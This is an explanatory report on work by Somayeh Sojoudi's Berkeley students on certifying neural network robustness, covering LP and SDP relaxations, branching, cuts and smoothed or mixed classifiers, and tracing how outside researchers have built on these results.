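# Somayeh Sojoudi's students and their influence on neural network certification

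## Who are Sojoudi's students, and what problem did they work on?

Somayeh Sojoudi is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences and of mechanical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley. Her current IEEE Systems Council biography, *Somayeh Sojoudi*, lists her as a 2026 IEEE Fellow, and an older one lists a 2013 doctorate in control and dynamical systems from Caltech. Her field is optimization and its uses in control, power systems and machine learning. Several of her doctoral students have used optimization to try to prove that a neural network's answer will stay the same when someone disturbs its input.

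### The certification problem

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. Neural network classifiers do this well on ordinary data, but a very small change to the input can change the answer. Anderson (2024), in *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, gives the example of altered images that a person couldn't distinguish from the originals, but that led an autonomous vehicle's vision system to mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. Such attacks can reveal that a network is fragile but can't prove that it is safe, because an untried attack might succeed. Certification is meant to provide that proof by showing that no allowed disturbance of an input can change the network's output in a forbidden way.

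Write f_k(x) for the score that the network gives to class k on input x; the class with the highest score is the answer. Take an input x₀ whose correct class is i, and allow any disturbance of size at most ε. For each rival class j, the quantity of interest is the smallest value of f_i(x) − f_j(x) over all x within ε of x₀. If that minimum is positive for every j, then no input in the neighborhood gets a different answer, and the network is certified at x₀. A certified radius is the size of disturbance around an input within which such a proof rules out any change of classification. (Size needs a norm. The ℓ∞-norm limits the change to each pixel separately, the ℓ2-norm limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1-norm limits the sum of the changes. A radius of 0.1 in one norm is a quite different promise from a radius of 0.1 in another.)

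The minimum is hard to find. Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z), which makes the whole network piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, so N units that can switch within the neighborhood allow up to 2^N combinations. The margin f_i − f_j is generally nonconvex across these combinations, so a search can settle in a local minimum and miss a lower one elsewhere. Certification can't rely on such a search, because overestimating the minimum can make an unsafe network appear safe.

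So one instead computes a lower bound by solving a relaxation, an easier convex problem that contains the original one. The relaxation allows every input and output the real network can produce, along with some it can't, so its minimum is at or below the true one. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the network is safe. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unsafe or the relaxation may be too loose. Anderson draws the relaxation as a convex set around the network's true outputs. If that set fits inside the safe region, the outputs do too, but if it is so loose that it extends outside the region, the method can't certify even a safe network.

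The least computationally demanding common relaxation is a linear program (LP), an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For a unit whose incoming value z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it replaces the bent line y = max(0, z) with the triangle defined by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). This can make the bound too loose to certify a safe network. For example, let x range over [−1, 1], let two units both receive x and output y₁ and y₂, and let the margin be 0.25 + y₁ − y₂. The two outputs are always equal in the real network, so the margin is always 0.25, but the LP lets them differ. At x = 0, the triangle permits y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.5, which lowers the bound to −0.25.

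Branching fixes this by splitting the input set into parts and bounding the network on each part separately. Cutting the interval at zero leaves each of the two units either always off or always on within each half, so the triangle collapses to a line and the LP returns the correct 0.25 on both halves. A network with many units has too many possible cuts to make them all, so the choice of cut matters a great deal. Another fix is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Its variables include products of pairs of unit values, so it can retain relations between units that the LP discards. In certification, an SDP is often tighter than an LP but takes more computation to solve.

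These methods all take the network as given. Another approach is to change the classifier so that it is easier to certify. The best-known way to do this is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a certified radius from the distribution of the answers. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, and it usually holds with high probability rather than with certainty because it relies on sampling.

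Experiments in this field report clean accuracy, measured on undisturbed inputs, and robust accuracy, measured on inputs that an attacker has disturbed within a stated limit. A better attack may later lower robust accuracy, but not a certified radius. Methods that raise robust accuracy tend to lower clean accuracy. Bai (2025), in *Efficient and Reliable Optimization for Deep Learning and Media Generation*, blames this trade-off for practitioners' reluctance to use robust models.

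Uptake is what outside authors, meaning authors other than the group's members and their co-authors, do with a result. They may cite it as background, compare their own method against it, extend it, or use it in a tool or system. A background citation is weak evidence of influence, and use in a tool or system is strong evidence. Uptake is evidence of influence only for the work that is taken up. Anderson's dissertation, for instance, tests one of its methods beside α,β-CROWN, a verifier that other researchers built, which is uptake of α,β-CROWN and not of Anderson's work.

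### Brendon Anderson

Among the group's dissertations, only Brendon Anderson's has certification as its main subject. Anderson submitted it in spring 2024 for a doctorate in mechanical engineering, with Sojoudi as committee chair. Anderson argues that certification problems look hopeless in general but have exploitable structure: ReLU networks are piecewise linear, deep networks are compositions of simpler maps, and a designer can build convexity into a classifier from the start. The first half covers certifying existing networks, using branching for LPs and SDPs, a min-max rewriting of ReLU networks, and a method for random noise. The second half covers designing classifiers that are easier to certify, using feature-convex networks and a locally biased form of randomized smoothing.

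When a disturbance comes from a noisy sensor rather than an attacker, the worst case may be so rare that it hardly matters. Unlike the other methods, Anderson's method for random noise therefore gives a lower bound on the probability that the output is safe. It draws noisy inputs, runs the network on them, and solves a convex optimization problem over the outputs.

A simplified case shows why samples can support a guarantee. If N independent noisy inputs all give safe outputs, then with confidence 1 − δ the true probability of an unsafe output is at most ln(1/δ)/N. A thousand safe samples and δ = 0.001 give a bound of about 0.7 percent. Calculating this bound requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings. Anderson's method also localizes the outputs. It fits a simple set, such as a ball, that contains them with high probability, and requires this set to stay inside the safe region.

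These two aims can conflict. The smallest ball that contains the outputs may extend outside the safe region even when the outputs themselves are safe. A procedure that first finds the tightest ball and then checks it for safety will then wrongly refuse a certificate. Anderson's procedure combines both aims in one optimization and gives up a little tightness. In the dissertation's illustration, it certifies a case that the tightest ball misses. Fitting a set requires more samples than simple counting would, so Anderson uses the compositional structure to draw samples from a shallower surrogate network instead of the deep original. This takes less time but yields a somewhat lower bound on the probability of safety.

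The experiments include ReLU networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball. Anderson's bound closely matched that of DeepPAC, an existing probabilistic method, when the ball was small, and was noticeably tighter when the ball was large. The MNIST averages rest on ten inputs per setting, with rival classes chosen at random, so they are stronger evidence that the method works than of how much it improves the bound. A high probability of safety under noise does not protect against an attacker, who will look for the rare unsafe inputs that the guarantee allows. The guarantee is therefore weaker than strict certification, although it may well be the relevant one for a sensor. An appendix to the chapter adds a distributionally robust version for when the noise distribution is uncertain.

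Anderson became an assistant professor of mechanical engineering at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo in September 2024, according to Anderson's homepage, *Brendon G. Anderson*. A university interview from December 2024, Villanueva's *CENG Faculty Spotlight*, confirms the post, and in it Anderson names safety guarantees for machine learning as a primary objective. The homepage's latest news, from March 2025, includes an internal research grant for 2025–2026. Two undergraduates had joined Anderson's group that January, and the *Research Group* page lists both as working on safe machine learning with high-dimensional data. By then, Anderson was also working on evolutionary game theory and the control of distributed systems.

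### Samuel Pfrommer and Yatong Bai

For Samuel Pfrommer and Yatong Bai, certification was one subject among several. In *Safety, Robustness, and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Pfrommer (2025) argues that AI systems will soon act with much less human supervision, so people will need grounds for trusting them. The thesis has three parts, which follow its title. The first is about safe control. The second includes the work on certification, extending randomized smoothing and introducing feature-convex networks. The third is about language-model recommendations and interpretable models. Sojoudi chaired this committee too, and the degree is in electrical engineering and computer sciences.

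The feature-convex networks also fill a chapter of Anderson's dissertation. Both dissertations drew on a 2023 paper that the two students wrote with Julien Piet and Sojoudi, so counting the group's results by dissertation counts this one twice.

Pfrommer has no documented position after Berkeley. Pfrommer's last documented work is a paper on explanations of features inside neural networks at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. ML Anthology's *Pfrommer, Samuel* page lists the paper with George Ma and Sojoudi as co-authors.

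Bai's dissertation, also completed under Sojoudi in spring 2025, covers an even wider range of topics. Its common theme is that engineers often train models in ways that don't match the conditions in which people use them. Its work on certification derives certified radii for mixed classifiers, which combine an accurate network with a robust one. Later parts deal with manipulating AI search engines and generating audio.

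The dissertation opens, though, with a problem about training. Fitting even a small neural network is a nonconvex problem, and ordinary gradient descent may stop at a local optimum with no sign that a better one exists. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen published a convex reformulation in 2020, and Bai builds on it. The training data form a matrix X, with one row per example. A hidden unit with weights u is on for some rows and off for the others, and a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros records this pattern. Once D is fixed, the unit's output on the data is DXu, which is linear in u, and u produces the pattern D if it satisfies the linear inequalities (2D − I)Xu ≥ 0. So one can list the possible patterns D₁, …, D_P, give each a pair of weight vectors v_i and w_i (one for units that add to the output and one for units that subtract from it), and predict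 with the sum of D_iX(v_i − w_i). With a convex loss and a suitable penalty on the weights, this problem is convex, and its optimum matches that of the original network if that network has enough hidden units.

P grows very fast with the dimension of the data, so Bai samples the patterns and solves the resulting problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a large convex problem into smaller ones and solves them in turn. The algorithms' running time grows quadratically. Global optimality then holds only for the sampled problem, which approximates the full one. The theory mainly covers networks with one hidden layer, while deployed networks have many.

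Bai then extends the method to adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst disturbed version of each example. This puts a maximization inside the minimization, which normally makes a hard problem harder. In the convex version, the network fits a small box around each training point, and the problem stays tractable for common loss functions. In one small demonstration, with eight training points and a hundred test points, the robust version beat standard training at disturbance sizes from 0.1 to 0.9. Adversarial training aims to make a network harder to fool, but proving robustness for a new input still requires certifying the trained network.

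This was the group's earliest work with Bai, who arrived at Berkeley in August 2020 and whose first paper on it appeared that December. A later paper with Tanmay Gautam and Sojoudi placed second of 48 in a 2021 student competition run by the data mining section of INFORMS, the operations research society. Bai's news page also lists internships at Scale AI, Microsoft and Adobe Research, and its most recent entry is that Bai filed the dissertation in May 2025. Bai's employment since then is undocumented.

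### Tanmay Gautam and other colleagues

The title and year of any dissertation by Gautam are unconfirmed, as is Gautam's current position. The *Tanmay Gautam* page on dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science, lists papers with Sojoudi in every year from 2021 to 2024. They include the convex training papers with Bai, a paper on safe reinforcement learning with Pfrommer, and work on learned optimizers. The one closest to certification is a 2022 overview of robust training and certification, with Anderson and Sojoudi. By 2024 Gautam had turned to language models. ML Anthology's *Gautam, Tanmay* page lists a paper from that year at ICML, another leading conference, on fine-tuning language models with methods that use less memory. It has four co-authors, and Sojoudi is not one of them. The latest papers found are from 2024.

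Anderson's acknowledgments list more than a dozen colleagues at Berkeley, including Jingqi Li, Eli Brock and Hyunin Lee. This shows that they worked alongside Anderson, but not that they were Sojoudi's students, because the list also includes people who had other advisers or were no longer students.

### Ziye Ma

Ziye Ma is the exception, a co-author of certification papers who wrote a dissertation on an unrelated problem. *Solving Matrix Sensing to Optimality under Realistic Settings*, which Ma completed in 2024 with Sojoudi as adviser, is about recovering a matrix from a limited number of measurements. The unknown matrix M is large but has low rank, so it contains far less information than its size suggests. A symmetric matrix with a thousand rows has 500,500 free entries, but only 4,990 degrees of freedom if its rank is five. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. Problems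 of this kind arise in medical imaging and recommender systems.

The usual shortcut, the Burer–Monteiro factorization, writes M as UUᵀ for a thin matrix U and searches over U by local steps. This takes little computation but makes the problem nonconvex. Earlier theory shows that the search still succeeds when the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. The restricted isometry property (RIP) constant measures how closely they do this, and smaller is better. A small constant requires many measurements, and Ma objects that measurements are often scarce in practice, in which case the guarantees do not apply.

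The dissertation seeks guarantees in this harder regime. Its first remedy is over-parametrization, which means giving U more columns than the rank of M requires. The extra columns add directions in which a stuck search can escape. The dissertation then examines what can be done without them and how measurement noise affects recovery of the true matrix. This work has a modest link to neural networks. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs computes the sum of (u_j·x)², which equals xᵀUUᵀx, so each training example acts as one measurement of UUᵀ and training the network is matrix sensing. But this link concerns whether training finds the best weights, whereas certification concerns what a network does once its weights are fixed.

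Ma is now an assistant professor of computer science at City University of Hong Kong, leads a laboratory there, and holds an adjunct position at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, according to the undated *Personal Website of Ziye(Gaven) Ma*. The research Ma describes continues the dissertation, combining the theory of nonconvex optimization with practical work on more efficient training and smaller models, but it does not include certification.

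### Salar Fattahi and the graphical lasso

Salar Fattahi belongs to an earlier generation of students and was co-advised by Sojoudi and Javad Lavaei, according to Fattahi's *CV* from about January 2024. Lavaei also sat on the committees of Anderson, Bai and Pfrommer. Fattahi's doctorate at Berkeley was in industrial engineering and operations research, and the dissertation, *Structure-Aware Methods in Large-Scale Computational Problems*, dates from 2020. Fattahi became an assistant professor at the University of Michigan in August of that year and still held the post at the time of the CV.

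Fattahi and Sojoudi's best-known joint result concerns the graphical lasso, a statistical method for finding which pairs of variables are directly related once all the others are taken into account. The method estimates the inverse of the covariance matrix, with a penalty λ that pushes weak entries to zero, and the remaining nonzero entries are the links. The problem is convex but slow to solve when there are thousands of variables. A crude but faster alternative is to take the covariance matrix itself and delete every off-diagonal entry smaller than λ in absolute value. Fattahi and Sojoudi proved that the two methods find the same links under conditions that tend to hold when the penalty is large and the graph is sparse, so the faster method can replace the graphical lasso in those cases. If the links form no loops, an explicit formula gives the full graphical lasso solution. The paper won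 a best paper award from the data mining section of INFORMS in 2018 and appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2019.

The graphical lasso result is not neural network certification work, since it involves no classifier and no disturbance of an input. Any influence it has had on statistics is therefore separate from the influence of Sojoudi's students on certification. The CV also lists a paper with "Global Optimality Certification" in its title, but that paper is about certifying that an optimization algorithm has found the best solution, not how a neural network behaves under attack.

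## How did the group tighten LP and SDP certificates, and who built on that?

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how the group's methods differ. Let f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1. The function is zero up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so its true maximum is 0.5. Suppose the task is to certify that f never exceeds 0.6. (The group's papers on relaxations mostly work with a maximum, as here, instead of a minimum margin. Flipping the sign turns one problem into the other, and the relaxation then gives an upper bound.)

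### Splitting the inputs of an LP

As before, the LP replaces each of the two units, with outputs y₁ and y₂, with a triangle set by the bounds l and u on the unit's incoming value. For y₁ the bounds are l = −1 and u = 1, so the triangle's upper edge gives y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. At x = 0.5 the LP therefore allows y₁ = 0.75 and y₂ = 0. Its bound is 0.75, which is too high to certify the claim.

We now split the inputs at x = 0. On the left half, both units are always off and the bound is 0. On the right half, y₁ = x exactly and the bound is 0.5. The overall bound is the larger of the two, 0.5, which certifies the claim. The unit behind y₂ still has its triangle on the right half, but this does not loosen the bound. Because y₂ enters f with a minus sign, the LP pushes it down onto the lower edges of the triangle, which match the true function.

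*Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method. A first-layer unit receives w·x, where w is a row of the weight matrix (one can absorb the bias into x). Cutting the input set along w·x = 0 makes the unit linear on each part, so its relaxation there is exact. Cutting along every row makes the LP exact for a network with one hidden layer, but n units can then require 2^n separate LPs. If only a few cuts are feasible, one has to choose which rows to cut along.

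Anderson and colleagues prove that finding the rows that minimize the actual relaxation error is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it is unlikely to exist. They minimize an upper bound on the error instead, which is why they call their rule worst-case optimal. The rule scores each unit and cuts the one with the highest score. A unit that enters the output with weight c > 0 scores c·u·(−l)/(u − l), and a unit with negative c scores zero. Without the factor c, the score is the height of the triangle above the kink, which is the most by which the LP can overestimate that unit. The full formula also depends on the size of the input set, but dropping that part did not hurt their experimental results. In the example, y₁ scores 0.5 and y₂ scores 0, so the rule cuts at x = 0.

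A cut at x = 0.5 would have worked as well, because a shorter interval also tightens the bounds for y₁. The rule doesn't account for this effect, since its proof holds the other units' bounds fixed. So a cut that is optimal in the worst case may not be the best one for a particular network.

The guarantee covers only one hidden layer. For deeper networks, the paper offers a heuristic that is much cruder than the one-layer rule. It treats each hidden layer's outputs as class scores, finds the most active unit and the runner-up for the unperturbed input, and estimates how far the relaxation might exaggerate the runner-up's lead. Only the runner-up has positive weight in this calculation, so just one unit per layer gets a nonzero score.

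### What the SDP adds, and where it fails

An SDP describes the unit differently, using the fact that y equals max(0, z) exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, so Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, who introduced this relaxation in 2018, put the number 1, the inputs and the unit outputs into one vector and treated the matrix of all pairwise products as the unknown, which makes every condition linear in the matrix. A true matrix of products has no negative eigenvalues and has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The SDP keeps the eigenvalue condition but drops the rank condition, which is the only nonconvex one, so the entry that stands for x² no longer has to equal the square of x.

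On trained networks, the SDP can improve greatly on the LP, but it takes much longer to run. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (2023), tested both on 100 MNIST images, using a network with five hidden layers of 100 units each. The SDP certified 52 images and the LP certified none, but the SDP took 6,760 seconds per image, compared with 2.8 seconds for the LP.

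In the small example, though, the SDP gives the same value as the LP, 0.75, with x = 0.5, y₁ = 0.75 and y₂ = 0. The entry for x² is 1, when it should be 0.25.

In 2020, Richard Zhang studied when the SDP is exact. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (2023), say he proved that it can be exact for one hidden layer but becomes loose for several. Ma and Sojoudi, in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), cite the same work to say that the SDP isn't tight even with one layer. Both readings hold because exactness depends on the case. The example has only one hidden layer and still has a gap of 0.25.

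Zhang's criterion is geometric. Factoring the SDP's matrix turns every quantity into a vector, and the quantity's value is that vector's projection onto a fixed unit vector e. The relaxation is exact only if all these vectors lie along e. In the example, the vector for x has length 1 and projection 0.5, so it is at 60 degrees to e, which the SDP allows. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that another SDP, DeepSDP, is exact under certain conditions, even without the extra constraints that link pairs of units.

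Splitting helps the SDP in a different way, by tightening the limit on the x² entry, which is (a + b)x − ab on an interval [a, b]. A cut at the kink doesn't make the unit exact, because the basic SDP uses bounds on the network's inputs but not on each unit's incoming value. Splitting the example at x = 0 lowers the limit at x = 0.5 from 1 to 0.5, and the SDP bound drops from 0.75 to about 0.604, still slightly too high for a certificate. Four equal intervals lower the bound to about 0.521, which is enough.

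Anderson and colleagues define a measure of how far the SDP's solution is from rank one. For networks with one hidden layer, they show that splitting the input set into equal intervals along a given coordinate minimizes this measure. They then derive which coordinate to split to minimize the worst-case error. The LP method instead splits along a row of weights, at a unit's kink.

### How much the branching helped

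The paper tests both methods on classifiers for MNIST, the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, and the Wisconsin breast cancer data. Branching significantly raised the share of test inputs certified, and the branched SDP certified more than the branched LP. The most informative comparison is with filtered smart branching, an existing heuristic that quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. α,β-CROWN used this heuristic to win the field's annual verification competition in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

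The group's LP rule outperformed filtered smart branching on small and moderate networks with one hidden layer, and the two performed comparably on large, deep networks. The advantage therefore disappears at about the point where the proof stops applying, and the networks that people most want to certify are beyond that point. Still, matching the heuristic of a winning verifier is a respectable result for a rule that takes one line to compute.

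The group published the LP partition at a conference in 2020. The hardness proof and the SDP splits followed in a January 2021 preprint, and the journal version appeared in 2025. Outside authors have therefore had years to use these results.

### Ma and Sojoudi's sequential cuts

Ma and Sojoudi add constraints, called cuts, to a single SDP instead of branching into many problems. The cuts remove false solutions while keeping every true one.

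Ma and Sojoudi first show that an obvious candidate, the reformulation-linearization technique (RLT), does not tighten this SDP. RLT multiplies valid linear constraints together to obtain new ones. For this SDP, the only product not already present comes from multiplying y ≥ z by itself, and they prove that the SDP implies it anyway, so adding it would only increase the computation time. RLT can help when an SDP has more linear constraints to multiply. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio later obtained tighter bounds from RLT cuts in an SDP that also contains the LP's triangle constraints.

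The gap comes from a condition that the SDP leaves out. The true problem requires X̃ = x̃x̃ᵀ, where x̃ is the vector of all inputs and unit outputs, and X̃ is the matrix that stands for the pairwise products of its entries. The SDP requires only that X̃ − x̃x̃ᵀ have no negative eigenvalues, so X̃ can be too large but not too small. Ma and Sojoudi want to restore the other half of the equality by requiring φᵀ(X̃ − x̃x̃ᵀ)φ ≤ 0 for chosen directions φ. Adding this nonconvex cut directly to the SDP would make the problem nonconvex again.

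Their way around this is disjunctive programming, which handles conditions of the form "one of these must hold". In outline, a round goes like this:

1. Solve the current SDP, and stop if its bound is good enough to certify the network.
2. Otherwise, pick a direction φ in which the solution breaks the nonconvex condition, and divide the range of φᵀx̃ into intervals.
3. On each interval, replace the curve (φᵀx̃)² by its secant, the straight line through its end points. Every true solution lies on or below the secant of its own interval.
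4. Solve a small linear program that looks for one linear inequality that holds on all the intervals but excludes the current solution. Add it to the SDP and start again.

In the example, when the range of x is split at zero, the secants require the x² entry to be at most −x on the left or at most x on the right. The false solution has x = 0.5 and an entry of 1, so it satisfies neither bound. An inequality such as y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.61 holds on both halves and excludes the false solution. Adding this cut gives a single problem the benefit of the split. An invalid cut would invalidate a certificate, but Ma and Sojoudi can prove that their cuts are valid because the linear program derives the inequality from all the intervals.

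In the paper's theory and experiments, the gap closes as the number of cuts grows. A single round is guaranteed only not to widen the gap, so it may leave the gap unchanged.

The method's main weakness is its running time. According to Lan and colleagues, each iteration of the standard solver takes time of order n³m + n²m² + m³ on an SDP with an n × n matrix and m constraints. Here n counts the inputs and the units of all hidden layers together, and every cut raises m. The SDP is already slow to solve for a few hundred units before any cuts are added, and the method has to solve it repeatedly.

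### Rewriting the network as minimums and maximums

Anderson's dissertation also describes a method that uses neither splitting nor cuts. Any continuous piecewise linear function, and so any ReLU network, can be written as a maximum of minimums of linear functions (or a minimum of maximums). In the example, f(x) = max(0, min(x, 0.5)). To find the largest value of f, one maximizes each inner minimum separately and takes the largest result. Maximizing min(x, 0.5) is an LP that makes t as large as possible subject to t ≤ x and t ≤ 0.5. This gives the exact answer, 0.5, without any relaxation.

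The formula is hard to obtain because the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. Anderson's test cases are therefore modest. One is a vehicle-braking problem, and the other is a comparison with α,β-CROWN on distinguishing threes from eights in MNIST. They illustrate the method but are weak evidence about large networks.

### Who has taken up the work

Outside authors have paid more attention to the sequential cuts than to the branching. No outside tool is documented as using either.

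The most substantial response is the paper by Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio. They describe the nonconvex cuts and criticize them for scaling poorly, since the method needs the full SDP plus many linear cuts. They also adopt Ma and Sojoudi's argument that an earlier method by Luo, Bai and Peng restores part of the missing condition only in the direction of the objective, which for a neural network involves little more than the last hidden layer. Lan and colleagues therefore impose vᵀ(P − xxᵀ)v = 0 on a separate, smaller matrix P for each pair of neighboring layers, with v built from units that are always on. They solve the resulting problem through a series of convex SDPs whose size stays about the same.

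That constraint looks very much like a Ma and Sojoudi cut, but the paper names Luo, Bai and Peng as its inspiration, and its experiments don't include the sequential method. The paper discusses the group's work and uses the group's criticism of a rival, so it does more than cite the work as background, but it doesn't extend it.

The new method, IterSDP, certified 83 of 100 images on the network with five hidden layers of 100 units, compared with 75 for the best earlier SDP method and 78 for β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier. IterSDP took 3,749 seconds per image, while β-CROWN took 238. With eight hidden layers, IterSDP certified fewer images than β-CROWN, 47 compared with 69.

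The 2023 paper by Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio more clearly draws similar ideas from other sources. It relaxes a nonconvex condition with a secant and then halves the interval, which resembles both Ma and Sojoudi's construction and the even SDP splits of Anderson and colleagues. Lan and colleagues take the decomposition behind their constraints from a 2019 optimization paper by Lu and others, and the midpoint rule from a 2018 one by Deng and others. They cite the nonconvex cuts only as one of several ways to tighten an SDP.

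*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites both lines of the group's work, again as background. It lists the branching preprint among SDP methods that are too slow for realistic networks, and the nonconvex cuts among refinements of the SDP, but it neither tests nor extends them. It instead improves bound propagation, the fast technique behind the CROWN verifiers, which passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer. When the disturbance is an ℓ2 ball, bound propagation first encloses the ball in a box. With n inputs, the box's corners are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear bounds but uses an SDP argument to recompute their constant terms for the ball. This adds one parameter per layer, whereas an ordinary SDP needs about n².

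The field has since moved to much larger networks than those the group worked on. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65 thousand neurons, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5 percent of 200 images, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN certified 2.5 percent and β-CROWN 5 percent, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 72.5 percent. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of ordinary SDP methods at about 10 thousand neurons. They had retrained all the networks so that their outputs change slowly with the input, which makes certification easier. SDP-CROWN is faster than a full SDP but less tight. On the smallest MNIST network, it certified 32.5 percent of images, while a full SDP certified 53 percent.

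Other recent SDP work shows no visible influence from the group. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) certify an image against all rival classes with one SDP instead of one per class. On a network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they certified 121 of 139 correctly classified images at about 2,091 seconds each. An earlier SDP took 92,776 seconds on the one image they tried it on. They build on Raghunathan's relaxation and on later SDPs from Lomuscio's circle, including the RLT cuts. None of their 46 references is to the group's work. They cite IterSDP, but that indirect link is not evidence that Ma and Sojoudi's cuts shaped the work.

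Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed only one citation of the sequential paper in April 2026, but at least four outside papers cite it: the two from 2023, SDP-CROWN, and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026). All four use the preprint's earlier title, *Strengthened SDP Verification of Neural Network Robustness via Non-Convex Cuts*. Crossref easily misses these citations because it counts only references that publishers deposit and that it can match to the published version. Google Scholar also searches preprints and tries to merge their versions, and it usually reports more citations. Confusing authors who share a surname can also inflate a count. The "Anderson et al. 2020" in both 2023 papers is Ross Anderson's work on mixed-integer programming, not Brendon Anderson's on branching.

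## How did the group build classifiers with guarantees, and who uses them?

Besides tightening relaxations, the group has designed classifiers that are easier to certify, several of which start from randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier returns the most common answer when random noise is added to the input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability at least p_A, and every other answer has probability at most p_B, then the certified ℓ2 radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this formula in 2019. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

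### From biased smoothing to mixed classifiers

The noise in standard smoothing has mean zero, so it does nothing for a linear classifier, whose decision stays the same after averaging. In 2022, Anderson and Sojoudi proposed locally biased smoothing, which lets the noise have a nonzero mean that depends on the input. Take a two-class classifier that answers with the sign of a score g(x). To a first approximation, the best bias moves the input toward its true class. Nobody knows the true class at test time, so a second classifier, the direction oracle, supplies a guess h(x) of +1 or −1. The new score is

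g(x) + γ·h(x)·‖∇g(x)‖*,

where γ limits the size of the bias and ‖∇g(x)‖* is roughly the most that g can change when the input moves by one unit. If g(x) = 0.2, the gradient term is 1, γ = 0.5 and the oracle guesses −1, the score becomes −0.3 and the answer flips.

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, report that this method beat ordinary smoothing on two-class problems when the oracle copied the label of the nearest training example. But nearest-neighbor classifiers get only about 35 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images right, while an adversarially trained network can get 50 percent right under attack. They therefore made a robust neural network the oracle and extended the method to many classes. They also tried several ways of using gradients to weight the two models, and found that a constant weight worked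 best. What remains is a weighted average. If the accurate model gives class i probability q_i(x) and the robust model gives it h_i(x), the mixed classifier uses

(1 − a)·q_i(x) + a·h_i(x).

The guarantee has a short proof. Let y be the robust model's answer, and let m be its margin, the gap in probability between y and the runner-up. At worst, an attacker can make the accurate model put all its probability on one rival class, which takes 1 − a off y's lead over that rival. The robust model, with weight a, adds at least a·m to the lead. So y stays ahead, or at worst ties, as long as m is at least (1 − a)/a. With a = 0.8, the required margin is 0.25, because the accurate model can take away at most 0.2 and the robust model adds at least 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If a is below 1/2, the required margin is above 1, which no model can reach. The proof also requires probabilities because raw scores have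 no upper limit, so the accurate model could outweigh the robust one by any amount.

The margin has to hold at every point in the neighborhood, so the robust model still needs a proven margin. If each of its class probabilities changes by at most L per unit of disturbance, the margin shrinks by at most 2L per unit, and the certified radius is (m − (1 − a)/a)/(2L), with m measured at the original input. For a robust model built by randomized smoothing, Bai and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which replaces p_A in the standard formula with a·p_A and p_B with a·p_B + 1 − a. These substitutions treat the accurate model as if it always gave all its weight to the runner-up. In the example above, a = 0.8 turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.72 and 0.28, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.29.

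Mixing therefore reduces the certified radius when the robust model stays the same. But the accurate model may restore enough clean accuracy to allow a robust model smoothed with more noise, which can certify larger radii. Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with clean accuracy held fixed. Under the general bound, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. Under the tighter bound, the plain smoothed classifier could certify more images. They suggest that smoothed models may be poorly suited to mixing because their correct answers often have small margins.

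### What mixing gains under attack

The stronger results are measurements of accuracy under attack, and they depend on robust networks tending to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues measured this on a small CIFAR-10 network using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The robust model's margin averaged 0.774 on attacked images that it classified correctly, but 0.434 on clean images that it got wrong. With a = 0.65, the threshold (1 − a)/a is about 0.54, between the two averages. When the accurate model is confident, it can therefore correct many of the robust model's mistakes on clean images while leaving most of its correct answers under attack unchanged.

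Adaptive smoothing uses a third network to choose *a* for each input. This mixing network is adapted from a detector of attacked images and takes intermediate features from both models as input. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the third network. It keeps only the accurate model's predicted class and reshapes the robust model's scores with a formula that has three adjustable numbers. The formula pushes small margins toward zero and enlarges big ones, so a small threshold can separate them. On CIFAR-100 the chosen *a* was 0.986, which requires a margin of only about 0.014 after reshaping.

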